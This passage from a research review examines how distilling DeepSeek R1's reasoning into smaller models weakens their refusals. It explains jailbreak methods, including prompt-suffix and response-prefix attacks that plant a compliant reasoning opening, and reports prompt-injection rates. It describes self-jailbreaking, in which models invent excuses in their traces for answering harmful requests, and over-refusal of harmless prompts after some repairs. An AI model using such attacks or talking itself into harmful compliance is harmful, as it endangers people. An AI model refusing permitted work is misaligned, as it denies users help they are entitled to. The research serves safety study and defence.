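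These scores count only the final answer, so the distilled model's visible reasoning trace cannot explain the gap between the two Llama models, whereas R1's trace explained much of its poor HarmBench score. When the judge read the distilled model's trace instead of its answer, the model's AirBench safety rate fell from 46.0% to 40.4%, widening the gap to 12.5 points. Anyone who downloads the model can read the trace.

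The AirBench average combines large differences in both directions. Llama 3.3 did more than 20 points better than its distilled version in some categories, including security risks and what the benchmark calls operational misuses. The distilled model did 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

The distilled model also resisted jailbreaks better. Attacks from the WildGuard collection succeeded against it in 74.6% of cases, compared with 82.1% for Llama 3.3. This contradicts Zhou and colleagues' statement that distillation consistently reduced safety in all their tests. They found cases in which a reasoning model's trace identified the danger and its answer was then fairly safe. However, the distilled model's advantage holds only if its traces are ignored. In the separate comparison of traces and answers, the judge rated 84.7% of its traces unsafe under these attacks, slightly more than the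 82.1% of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.3.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that override the model's task, succeeded in 39.0% of 251 cases after distillation, up from 25.1% before. All of the increase came from direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model. The success rate for those attacks rose from 15.8% to 33.7%. For instructions hidden in other material that the model reads, the rate was 58.2% for both models. The distilled model seems to have become more obedient to whoever is addressing it, which would fit a training set made up mostly of completed tasks.

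The distilled model refused fewer harmful requests than Llama 3.3, but there is no sign that it also refused fewer harmless ones. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the distilled model fully refused 4.4% and Llama 3.3 refused 2.4%. The difference is five prompts, too few to show that over-refusal got worse. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal record, the distilled model replied that it had no access to internal company information.

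Zhou and colleagues also asked how much an unsafe answer would help an attacker. For AirBench questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely, they scored the answers with two reward models that predict helpfulness. The distilled model's answers scored higher than Llama 3.3's, and R1's scored higher than V3's. In the phishing test, a grader rated the attackers' persuasion, rapport and argument from 0 to 5. The average was 1.61 for Llama 3.3 and 1.96 for the distilled model, and 2.17 for V3 and 2.89 for R1.

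A more capable model would plausibly write more useful harmful answers, but the scores may also reflect style, because reward models tend to give higher scores to long, well-organised text and the reasoning models' answers were more detailed and more structured. Neither score measures whether the instructions would work. The evidence is better for phishing, where persuasive writing is itself the harmful ability, although the grader was Llama 3.3, one of the models under test.

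In both the R1 and V3 pair and the Llama pair, the reasoning model was about 30 points less safe on the code interpreter test and somewhat harder to jailbreak, so these two changes are probably related to reasoning training in general. The pairs differed on AirBench, where distillation made Llama less safe but R1 was nearly 13 points safer than V3. The R1 result also conflicts with the earlier tests in which R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3 to direct questions. R1 had a last stage of training with a safety reward and the distilled Llama did not, which may be why only the distilled Llama became less safe on ordinary harmful requests. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess because R1 and V3 differ in other ways too.

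### All six students on a Chinese benchmark

In March 2025, China Unicom's researchers tested all six distilled models on CHiSafetyBench, the Chinese-language benchmark they had already used for R1 and V3. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* compares each distilled model with an instruct model and treats the two as the same model before and after distillation. According to DeepSeek's list of starting models, this is correct only for Llama 70B.

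The table shows the instruct model's percentage first, then the student's. "Responsible" is the study's measure of how often a model responds to a risky question by giving the user positive guidance. "Risks identified" is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

| Student | Refused | Responsible | Harmful | Risks identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0 → 59.0 | 49.2 → 47.1 | 15.8 → 7.1 | 51.5 → 54.4 |
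| Qwen 7B | 64.2 → 60.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 7.1 → 3.0 | 70.0 → 66.5 |
| Llama 8B | 60.7 → 59.4 | 44.7 → 50.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.2 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 1.3 | 91.6 → 81.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7 → 62.9 | 63.3 → 52.7 | 0.0 → 0.9 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| Llama 70B | 52.5 → 55.1 | 50.3 → 53.8 | 6.9 → 3.5 | 87.4 → 82.6 |
| Average | 60.7 → 59.4 | 55.6 → 50.7 | 5.6 → 3.1 | 76.2 → 74.0 |

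The averages give modest support at best to China Unicom's conclusion that distillation generally damages safety. Compared with their starting models, the distilled models scored 2.17 points lower on accuracy at identifying risks, 1.29 points lower on refusal rate and 4.93 points lower on responsible rate. Their rate of harmful answers, the most direct measure of safety here, was also 2.45 points lower, which is an improvement. More than half of that improvement comes from the smallest pair of models, in which the instruct model was specialised for maths and gave harmful answers to almost 16% of the questions.

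The Llama 70B pair is the only one made up of a distilled model and its actual starting model, Llama 3.3. The distilled model was safer on three of the four measures. It refused 12 more of the roughly 463 risky questions than Llama 3.3 did, and it gave 16 harmful answers, down from 32. On the fourth measure, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, it scored almost 5 points lower.

Zhou and colleagues found a loss of safety in this same pair of models. Language is one likely reason for the disagreement. China Unicom suggests that the two Llama-based students became safer because Llama had seen little Chinese text in pretraining and DeepSeek's samples contain a lot of it. A model that understands Chinese better can more easily recognize a risky question in Chinese.

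The subjects also differ. On questions about what the Chinese standard calls violations of values, the Llama 70B student refused 81.2%, up from 72.2% for Llama 3.3, and these questions accounted for most of the fall in harmful answers. On discrimination, it refused 19.8%, down from 25.9% for Llama 3.3, though its harmful answers did not increase. Neither subject closely resembles running malicious code, where the student did so badly in English. DeepSeek's general samples may have included refusals on politically sensitive subjects and few or none on cyberattacks. That would explain both results, and DeepSeek could confirm or refute it by publishing a count of the refusals on each subject.

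The Qwen 1.5B student started as a base model for maths, and its only further training was SFT on DeepSeek's samples. It refused 59% of the risky questions, as many as the instruct model did. It must have learned most of this from the samples, unless Alibaba's pretraining text contained a great many refusals. So DeepSeek included some refusals in the samples, at least on the subjects that this benchmark covers.

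Among the other students, DeepSeek started Qwen 14B and 32B from base models, which had never had the safety training that made the instruct versions harmless. China Unicom notes that the 14B and 32B models went from no harmful answers to about six and four respectively, and interprets this as distillation making harmless models harmful. The 14B student also had the largest fall in accuracy, almost 10 points. Because of where these students started, both results reflect shortfalls in what DeepSeek taught them and don't show whether distillation erodes existing refusals.

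The effects were generally small, except on discrimination. All six students were worse than the instruct models at recognising discriminatory content, and the Qwen 7B student was worse by 25 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a decline in all six models. Missing safety training in the base models can't fully explain it, since Llama 70B also fell, from 76.5% to 62.2%.

### What added safety training changed

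China Unicom then fine-tuned the six students and R1 on about 50,000 samples, about one sixteenth of the number DeepSeek had used for distillation. Some samples covered subjects such as discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The rest were reasoning problems, which the researchers included to preserve the models' ability to reason.

| Average of six models | Refused | Responsible | Harmful | Risks identified |
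|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 60.65 | 55.58 | 5.58 | 76.17 |
| Students | 59.36 | 50.65 | 3.13 | 74.00 |
| Students with added safety training | 66.92 | 65.88 | 1.55 | 83.12 |

The retrained students beat the instruct models on all four measures. With R1 included, the average refusal rate of the seven models rose from 60.54% to 68.93%. (The study's text puts this gain at 18.39 points, but the difference between the two figures is 8.39.)

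The models kept most of their reasoning ability. Changes in their scores ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1 on MATH-500, and from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 5.0 on GPQA. Programming scores fell for all the models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

A developer can therefore raise a student's score on this benchmark with few resources. The added samples covered some of the same subjects as the benchmark, so it is less clear how much safer the models became in general. China Unicom did not test jailbreaks. It also did not test harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so some of the extra refusals could be over-refusals.

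As with the safety-enhanced versions of R1, the result doesn't show what caused the original losses. An experiment that mixed the 50,000 samples into the original 800,000 would show whether Llama 3.3 keeps its refusals when the distillation data includes enough of them.

### Newer tests and newer students

Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. The R1-distilled models were among the three most vulnerable families. The researchers conclude that distilling reasoning into a model systematically degrades its safety, but their results for individual pairs of distilled and starting models are more mixed.

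They used two attacks based on imitation reasoning. In both, another model rewrites the harmful request as the opening of a reasoning trace, such as "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to", followed by the harmful act. A prompt suffix attack adds this text to the end of the user's message. A response prefix attack puts it at the start of the model's reply, so the model continues as if it had already agreed. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can use this second attack.

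The Llama 70B student's loss of safety was much larger than in the earlier studies. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the suffix attack succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after it. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 as the starting model, while DeepSeek names Llama 3.3, a later release. They also counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was harmful, which makes a model that writes traces more likely to be counted as unsafe. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, judging the trace instead of the answer changed the distilled model's safety rate by 13 points at most, which is too little to be the main reason for a 50-point rise.

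The form of the suffix attack may explain more. One of the sample training prompts DeepSeek published asks for a poem, and the reasoning trace opens with a sentence about needing to help the user write one. If thousands of samples open this way, a student model has learned that such an opening leads to a completed task, and the attack supplies that kind of opening.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives some support to this idea. The earlier finding that a refusal can depend on the first sentence of the trace came from the Llama 8B student, and the researchers saw the same pattern in the Qwen 7B student. DeepSeek built these two on base models from different companies but trained them on the same samples, so the shared weakness probably comes from the samples. The researchers caution that results from distilled models like these may not apply to reasoning models trained in other ways.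 Many safety studies use the distilled models because they are open and small.

Li and colleagues report no comparable loss under the suffix attack for the students built on base models. Distillation made Qwen2.5-32B more resistant to the attack and made little difference to Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One would expect this of models that rarely refused requests before distillation.

They also tested a newer student, which DeepSeek made by distilling the May 2025 version of R1 into Qwen3-8B. The table compares its attack success rate with that of the original Qwen3-8B on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks. Both models wrote reasoning traces.

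| Attack and text judged | Qwen3-8B | Newer R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt suffix, trace or answer | 16.1 | 9.0 |
| Prompt suffix, answer only | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Response prefix, trace or answer | 36.5 | 37.3 |
| Response prefix, answer only | 17.8 | 22.5 |

The newer student was clearly safer than Qwen3-8B under the suffix attack and slightly less safe under the prefix attack, so the loss of safety in the Llama 70B student did not simply recur with a newer teacher and student. One possible reason is that Qwen3-8B already reasoned before answering, whereas Llama 3.3 did not, so distillation replaced one style of reasoning with another. The updated R1 may also have been a safer teacher. Li and colleagues state that DeepSeek started from the instruct version of Qwen3-8B, but this is not certain. If DeepSeek used the base version, this is another comparison between two developers' post-training.

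However, a safe teacher does not guarantee a safe student. In the experiment that tried to pass on a teacher's refusals in several languages, jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time, but the students still became easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's few weaknesses. It also offers a simpler explanation, that students are trained only on the text of refusals and not on the process that led the teacher to refuse.

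The most direct evidence that reasoning traces can make models less safe comes from an experiment that did not use DeepSeek's samples. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares training on two sets of 20,000 maths examples with identical questions and final solutions, only one of which included long reasoning traces. Training on the set with traces substantially raised the attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests in all three models tested, and the researchers attribute the loss of safety more to the traces than to the maths. After this training, the models often justified complying, for instance by writing in the trace that the request was for educational purposes. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces and 67.3% after training with them. Ordinary maths solutions seem to account for some of the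 increase, since the rate rose even without traces, but the traces account for more of it.

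## How reasoning training weakens refusal, and what restores it

A model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its new training data contains nothing harmful. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* for models that answer without writing a reasoning trace. The usual explanation is forgetting. Training on a new task changes parameters that the refusals depend on, and nothing in the new data changes them back.

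Reasoning models may forget in the same way, but forgetting does not seem to be the only cause. Many of them write in the trace that a request is illegal or harmful, and then answer it. A model that had simply forgotten that the request was dangerous would treat it like any other.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025) named and measured this behaviour in *Self-Jailbreaking*. A model self-jailbreaks when it generates an excuse in its trace for answering a harmful request, though the user gave none. In one example, the user asks for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model writes in its trace that card theft is a serious crime, then that the user may be a security professional testing defences, and goes on to the plan. In other traces, the excuse is that the request is fictional, that answering would have some benefit, or that a legal exception might apply.

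The study covers nine reasoning models. The table gives the starting models as Yong and Bach list them.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT |
| R1 student, Qwen 7B | Qwen | SFT |
| R1 student, Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 | SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8B) | Phi-4-mini | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder (0.6B) | Qwen3 | Unknown |
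| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Reinforcement learning |
| UniReason (14B) | Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning |

The researchers gave each model the 313 harmful prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (detailed expert help), and any score of 2 or more counted as harmful. The starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time.

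GPT-5 also searched the traces for excuses and found them in the traces for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In a check on 250 human-labelled traces, 93.9% of the traces it flagged contained an excuse, and it flagged 93.0% of those that contained one. But in some models most of the harmful answers came without an excuse, and Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may be involved there.

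The rates of harmful answers include some weak ones, because a score of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail. The researchers also limited the traces to 500 tokens, and a longer trace might have ended differently.

The choice of starting model is a bigger problem. Both R1 students started from base models, so their results can't show that distillation removed refusals. According to a note in the study, Nemotron's developers started from an R1 student, so Nemotron may have inherited that student's weakness rather than acquired it through reinforcement learning.

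The s1.1 models allow a before-and-after comparison, which R1 does not. Their developers ran SFT on Qwen2.5 instruct models with only 1,000 reasoning examples, all science, maths and puzzles. Afterwards the 7B version gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the prompts. Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in the training data, so the model hadn't copied its excuses from there. The comparison shows that reasoning training can weaken refusals a model already has. The experiment with maths traces in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* supports the same conclusion.

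Yong and Bach also argue that the models still recognize the requests as harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to label the StrongREJECT prompts as safe or unsafe, the tested models were right 95% to 99% of the time. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is high partly because the instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as making excuses while clearly understanding that the request is harmful. And every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100%.

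### What changes inside the model

Measurements inside s1.1-7B are better evidence that the excuses matter. As a network processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that goes with a particular behaviour. Yong and Bach looked for a compliance direction in the Qwen model from which s1.1-7B was trained. They gave it 100 questions from XSTest under opposite instructions, such as always to help or always to decline, and compared the activations. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, with instructions that made the model label the questions safe or unsafe. The two directions are almost independent, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean that they were identical).

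At the last token of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than the Qwen model it came from. Part of the shift toward compliance therefore happens before the model writes any excuse for complying, which may be why so many harmful answers contain none.

The excuses then add to it. Across 102 hand-labelled examples, an excuse raised the compliance score by an average of 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. As a control, the researchers had the model rewrite the sentence from the same point in the trace until it contained no excuse. The rewritten sentences changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1 respectively, indistinguishable from no effect. Among the excuses, treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance the most, and assuming the user meant well lowered perceived harmfulness the most.

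Yong and Bach also reversed the effect by pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after an excuse. The harder they pushed, the more often the model refused. The excuses therefore help cause the harmful answer, at least in this one model.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that the failure occurs at the very end of the reasoning trace. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses a model's activations at one token to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. They trained it on 256 examples, using refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench and normal replies from ordinary chats. The probe was more than 95% accurate on examples it had not seen. The researchers then applied it to every token of the reasoning traces.

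In models that did badly on safety tests, including the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B models distilled from R1, the refusal score rose during the reasoning trace and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the trace before the answer. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no fall. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, the fall was smaller and the models refused more often.

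The researchers traced the fall in the score to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ran the probe on each head's output at the point where the score fell and found that a few heads strongly suppressed refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is hard to use as a remedy because switching off more heads can stop the model from producing usable text, and the same heads may have other functions.

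The probe may not measure an intention to refuse. All its examples of refusals came from harmful requests, and all its examples of normal replies came from ordinary chats, so it could have learned to detect harmful subjects instead. The high score in the middle of a trace would then mean only that the model represents the request as harmful. The experiment with the heads is stronger evidence because it changed what the models wrote.

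### Decisions in the first sentence

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether the text of the reasoning trace affects refusal. The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts and had four models (the same two R1 students, plus Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) write five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace. In all four models, fixing the trace greatly reduced the variation in answers, so the trace influences whether the model refuses. If the model had decided before it began to reason, its answers would vary as much within one trace as between traces.

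To find where in a trace the outcome is decided, the researchers took 32 prompts for each of two models, the Llama 8B student and gpt-oss-20b, choosing prompts on which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. The Llama student's ten completions often agreed after a single sentence, while agreement among gpt-oss-20b's completions grew gradually over the trace.

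In one test, the researchers used a request for instructions on identity theft and the use of stolen cards. They started the Llama student's trace with different sentences and scored 15 completions of each from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The average score was 0.00 when the sentence began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" and 0.98 when it described the model as "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft." The Qwen 7B student averaged 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two sentences.

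The second opening treats the request as a task to complete, like the imitation reasoning in the prompt suffix attack, which may be why it leads to an answer. However, a third opening, about trying to figure out how to educate someone on the crime, scored only 0.18 in the Llama student and 0.58 in the Qwen student, so this kind of phrasing does not reliably predict the outcome. The researchers also picked prompts on which the outcome varied from trace to trace, so most of the model's refusals may be less fragile.

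This result seems to conflict with the refusal cliff, and both studies tested the Llama 8B student. If the first sentence of a trace determines whether the model complies, a model that goes on to comply is unlikely to keep an intention to refuse until the last few tokens. The two results are compatible if Yin and colleagues' probe detects harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse. The first sentence would then determine whether the model complies, while the signal that the request is harmful would stay strong until the answer starts. Applying the probe to the identity theft traces would test this. If the probe measures intention, it should give low scores early in traces whose first sentence leads to compliance.

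### Whether distillation copies only the form of deliberation

The paper that reported the first-sentence finding suggests that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its purpose. This is a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety policies in its trace, and that alone could explain why its decisions form gradually.

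An easy test would be to repeat the sentence-by-sentence experiment on Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from a much larger Qwen3 model. If Qwen3-8B's decision whether to refuse forms gradually, distillation alone doesn't cause early decisions. The researchers propose testing the opening sentences on R1. If R1's refusals also depend on the first sentence, the distilled models copied this behavior accurately and lost nothing in distillation.

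A better experiment would train one copy of a base model on R1's traces, a second copy on gpt-oss-20b's traces, and a third by reinforcement learning without a teacher. If the hypothesis is right, both distilled copies will decide early and the third will not. If only the copy trained on R1's traces decides early, the cause is something in those traces.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compares distillation with a control that helps show how much of the damage any SFT would do. The control uses the same prompts and training recipe, but the model learns from human answers instead of a teacher's. The test items concern stereotypes, and the original models could decline to answer them. Where a model had reliably declined, both kinds of training made it choose stereotyped answers far more often than the original did when rerun. Distillation had a larger effect than training on human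 answers. This supports the idea that learning from a teacher adds to the ordinary damage of fine-tuning, although declining to endorse a stereotype is quite different from refusing a dangerous request.

### Preventing the loss with 50 examples

To test whether an omission in the training data was the cause, Yong and Bach trained s1.1-7B again, starting from the Qwen instruct model and adding 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. They chose the 50 at random from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which the trace checks a request against AI companies' usage policies. They did the same with an 8B Llama 3 model. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

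| Test | Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B with safety data | Llama 8B | Llama 8B with safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Requests put in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Start of the answer written by the attacker | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The 50 safety examples prevented nearly all of the loss of refusals on plain requests and most of it under jailbreak, without lowering the Qwen model's scores on maths and science. This is strong evidence that, for these models, training on reasoning alone erodes refusals only because the data contains nothing to maintain them. A developer who leaves out safety examples is therefore responsible for damage that about 5% more data would mostly have prevented.

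About 37% of the safe responses from the retrained Qwen model still had an excuse in the trace. The safety examples seem to have made the model less compliant overall, so that an excuse was no longer enough to make it answer.

Adding more data of the same kind helped little. A Llama model trained with the full STAR-1 set had attack success rates of 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak, hardly better than the model trained with 50 examples. The STAR-1 requests are plain, with no jailbreaks, and Yong and Bach conclude that training a model to resist jailbreaks requires including examples of them. RECAP, a more elaborate method, achieved attack success rates of 0.3% and 11.3% on the same two benchmarks.

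### Repairing a finished model

A developer who downloads a reasoning model has to restore its refusals after training has weakened them. In *RealSafe-R1*, researchers had R1 write 15,000 traces under explicit instructions on when to refuse, then fine-tuned models distilled from R1 on those traces. They report that the distilled models became better at resisting both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. They also report that the models kept their reasoning ability, because R1's traces stay close to what the models had already learned to write.

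The instructions given to R1 matter a great deal. In an experiment in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, researchers combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's answers without any special instruction. They kept the answers that a safety filter accepted, drew 1,000 at random and added 100 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the Qwen 7B student on this data and tested it with PAIR, a jailbreak method that uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the target's replies. Fine-tuning reduced PAIR's success rate only from 66% to 54%, a difference of six out of 50 test questions.

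The researchers then varied how they produced the safe answers. The table averages their results for four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and three students of R1 (Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 32B). All figures are percentages, and the last column averages three maths and programming benchmarks.

| Source of safe answers | Plain requests answered | PAIR success | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
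| No added training | 36.5 | 76.0 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1, no special instruction | 10.5 | 63.0 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, RealSafe instruction | 1.5 | 26.0 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, improved instruction | 1.0 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 3.5 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harms | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 30.0 | 38.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

R1's ordinary safe answers taught the models to refuse plain requests but not to resist jailbreaks. The researchers found a likely reason in the traces. In many of them, R1 rejects the harmful request but hesitates over a harmless-looking part of the jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. The safety filter did not remove these traces, and their share of the data doubled from 33% to 66% after filtering. Removing every other risky pattern from the data did not lower the attack success rate, but removing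 this one as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

The improved instruction therefore tells R1 to refuse immediately, in both the trace and the answer, and not to look for other ways to help. The short traces from GPT-4o worked about as well. Since the data that worked best trains models to decide quickly, it is doubtful that deciding gradually is safer in itself. Some reasoning is still necessary. When every harmful request in the data had the same stock refusal and an empty trace, the Qwen 7B student became no safer, and the Qwen 32B student's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2 to 52.2.

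In this repair study, 1,000 safety examples worked much better than 100, whereas Yong and Bach needed only 50. The two studies differ in both their tests and their tasks. Yong and Bach's examples had to preserve an instruct model's refusals during training. Three of the four models in the repair study were trained from base models and may have had few refusals to restore.

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce the number of examples needed for repair. They measured the fall in the refusal score on each of 40,000 safety examples and fine-tuned the Qwen 7B and Llama 8B students on the 700 with the largest falls. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, attack success fell from about 32% to 3% for the Qwen student and 5% for the Llama student. Training on all 40,000 lowered it to 1.0% and 2.5%. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, fell by about one point with the smaller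 set and by two or more with the full set. Yin and colleagues mainly compared the 700 examples with selections of 5,600 or more, so it remains possible that 700 chosen at random would do nearly as well.

### Training a model on its own refusals

One disadvantage of repairing a model with a teacher's answers is that the model also learns the teacher's way of writing. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had each model produce its own safety data. Before each harmful prompt, they added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then wrote a trace and a refusal, and a filter discarded unsafe responses. The model answered harmless prompts as usual. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the accepted responses, without the added sentence. The method relies on the model still being able to recognise harm, as the self-jailbreaking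 study suggests it can.

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are the same. Let p be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that the filter accepts, and p⁺ the distribution that remains after removing the rejected ones. For any distribution r that contains only accepted answers,

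KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The term −log α is the same for every source of safe answers. KL(r ‖ p⁺) is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the model's own safe answers require the smallest change. A teacher's answers require a larger one unless the teacher answers exactly as the student would. The sentence about refusing also shifts the model's answers, so on average ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than a teacher would only if that shift is smaller than the mismatch with the teacher. The researchers add that a smaller divergence does not by itself guarantee a better model.

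They compared ThinkSafe with several earlier repairs. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B in percent.

| Method | StrongREJECT, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.1 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| DirectRefusal | 5.8 | 35.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 57.5 | 43.9 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 7.7 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

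ThinkSafe offers the best balance here, though the repaired model still gave harmful answers to 29% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered a third of the StrongREJECT requests even after repair, perhaps because a model that starts out poor at recognising harm can't teach itself much.

Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset of safe responses and reasoning traces from a larger teacher, made this model less safe on plain harmful requests. The 4B model also became less safe, as its harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 41.2%.

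### The cost in over-refusal

DirectRefusal trains a model to refuse without reasoning. It produced the lowest harmful rate on StrongREJECT in the table, but the model then refused 61.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 1.2%. Over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 83.6% in the 0.6B model and from 0.8% to 32.0% in the 4B model. STAR-1 raised it less, to 22.4% in the 0.6B model. If the models were tested only on harmful prompts, DirectRefusal would rank among the best of these methods.

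Harmless examples in the training data prevent much of this over-refusal. In the study that compared sources of safe answers, the researchers also trained the Qwen 7B student without the 100 harmless prompts. It became slightly safer, with attack success of 1.3% to 2.0% instead of 4.0% to 7.3%, but it refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests, compared with at most 12% when the prompts were included. The training prompts and the 150 different test prompts all came from XSTest, so over-refusal may be higher on other kinds of harmless requests.

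Yong and Bach tested their repaired models on harmful requests, maths and science, and Yin and colleagues tested theirs on harmful requests and general knowledge. Neither study reports how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so the repairs may have had a drawback that the results don't show. This is less of a concern for the 50 examples than for the 700, because the 50 were only a small part of a dataset that otherwise consisted of problems to solve.

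### Whether computing power is the obstacle

These repairs need far less computing power than the training that makes them necessary. The comparison of safe answers used 1,100 examples, about 0.14% of the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for each student, and RealSafe-R1 used 15,000, or about 2%. Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on two Nvidia H100 chips and trained only a small set of added parameters. On Qwen3-0.6B, their method took about one seventh of the time of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, and produced a safer model that reasoned about as well. There is less evidence for larger models, since these studies stop at 32 billion parameters, but China Unicom's researchers retrained the full R1 with 50,000 examples.

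A developer with the budget to train a reasoning model can therefore also restore its refusals of plain harmful requests. Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to restore, and the main difficulty seems to be knowing which data to use. Training on safe answers that R1 wrote without guidance barely helped against the PAIR jailbreak, and training on SafeChain made some models worse. To notice such failures, a developer has to test for jailbreaks and over-refusal as well as plain requests, which takes more skill and labour than computing power.

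Further training may also undo the repair. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on 1,000 reasoning examples to produce s1.1 removed most of its refusals, and a later developer could probably do the same to a repaired model.

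## Reinforcement learning compared with distillation on the same starting models

The s1.1 models lost most of their refusals after SFT on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason. If a model trained that way keeps its refusals, the loss probably comes from copying another model's text rather than from learning to reason. Testing this requires training the same starting model both ways.

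The closest study is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Dongkyu Derek Cho and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon. They compared each of four Qwen2.5 models with versions that had received further training, six by RLVR and two by SFT. They trained three of the RLVR models and downloaded the other three and both SFT models.

### The pooled result

The researchers gave every model 1,418 harmful prompts. A thousand came from BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful requests, and the rest from four smaller sets on hate speech, controversial subjects, physical safety and general harm. One classifier labelled each answer harmful or harmless, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. The table gives the average change after training, with 95% intervals in brackets.

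| Training | Harmful answers, percentage points | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −3.2 (−4.1 to −2.3) | −0.019 (−0.040 to 0.006) |
| SFT | +24.75 (22.7 to 26.7) | +0.828 (0.784 to 0.871) |

Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains a model's safety guardrails while SFT reliably makes it more harmful.

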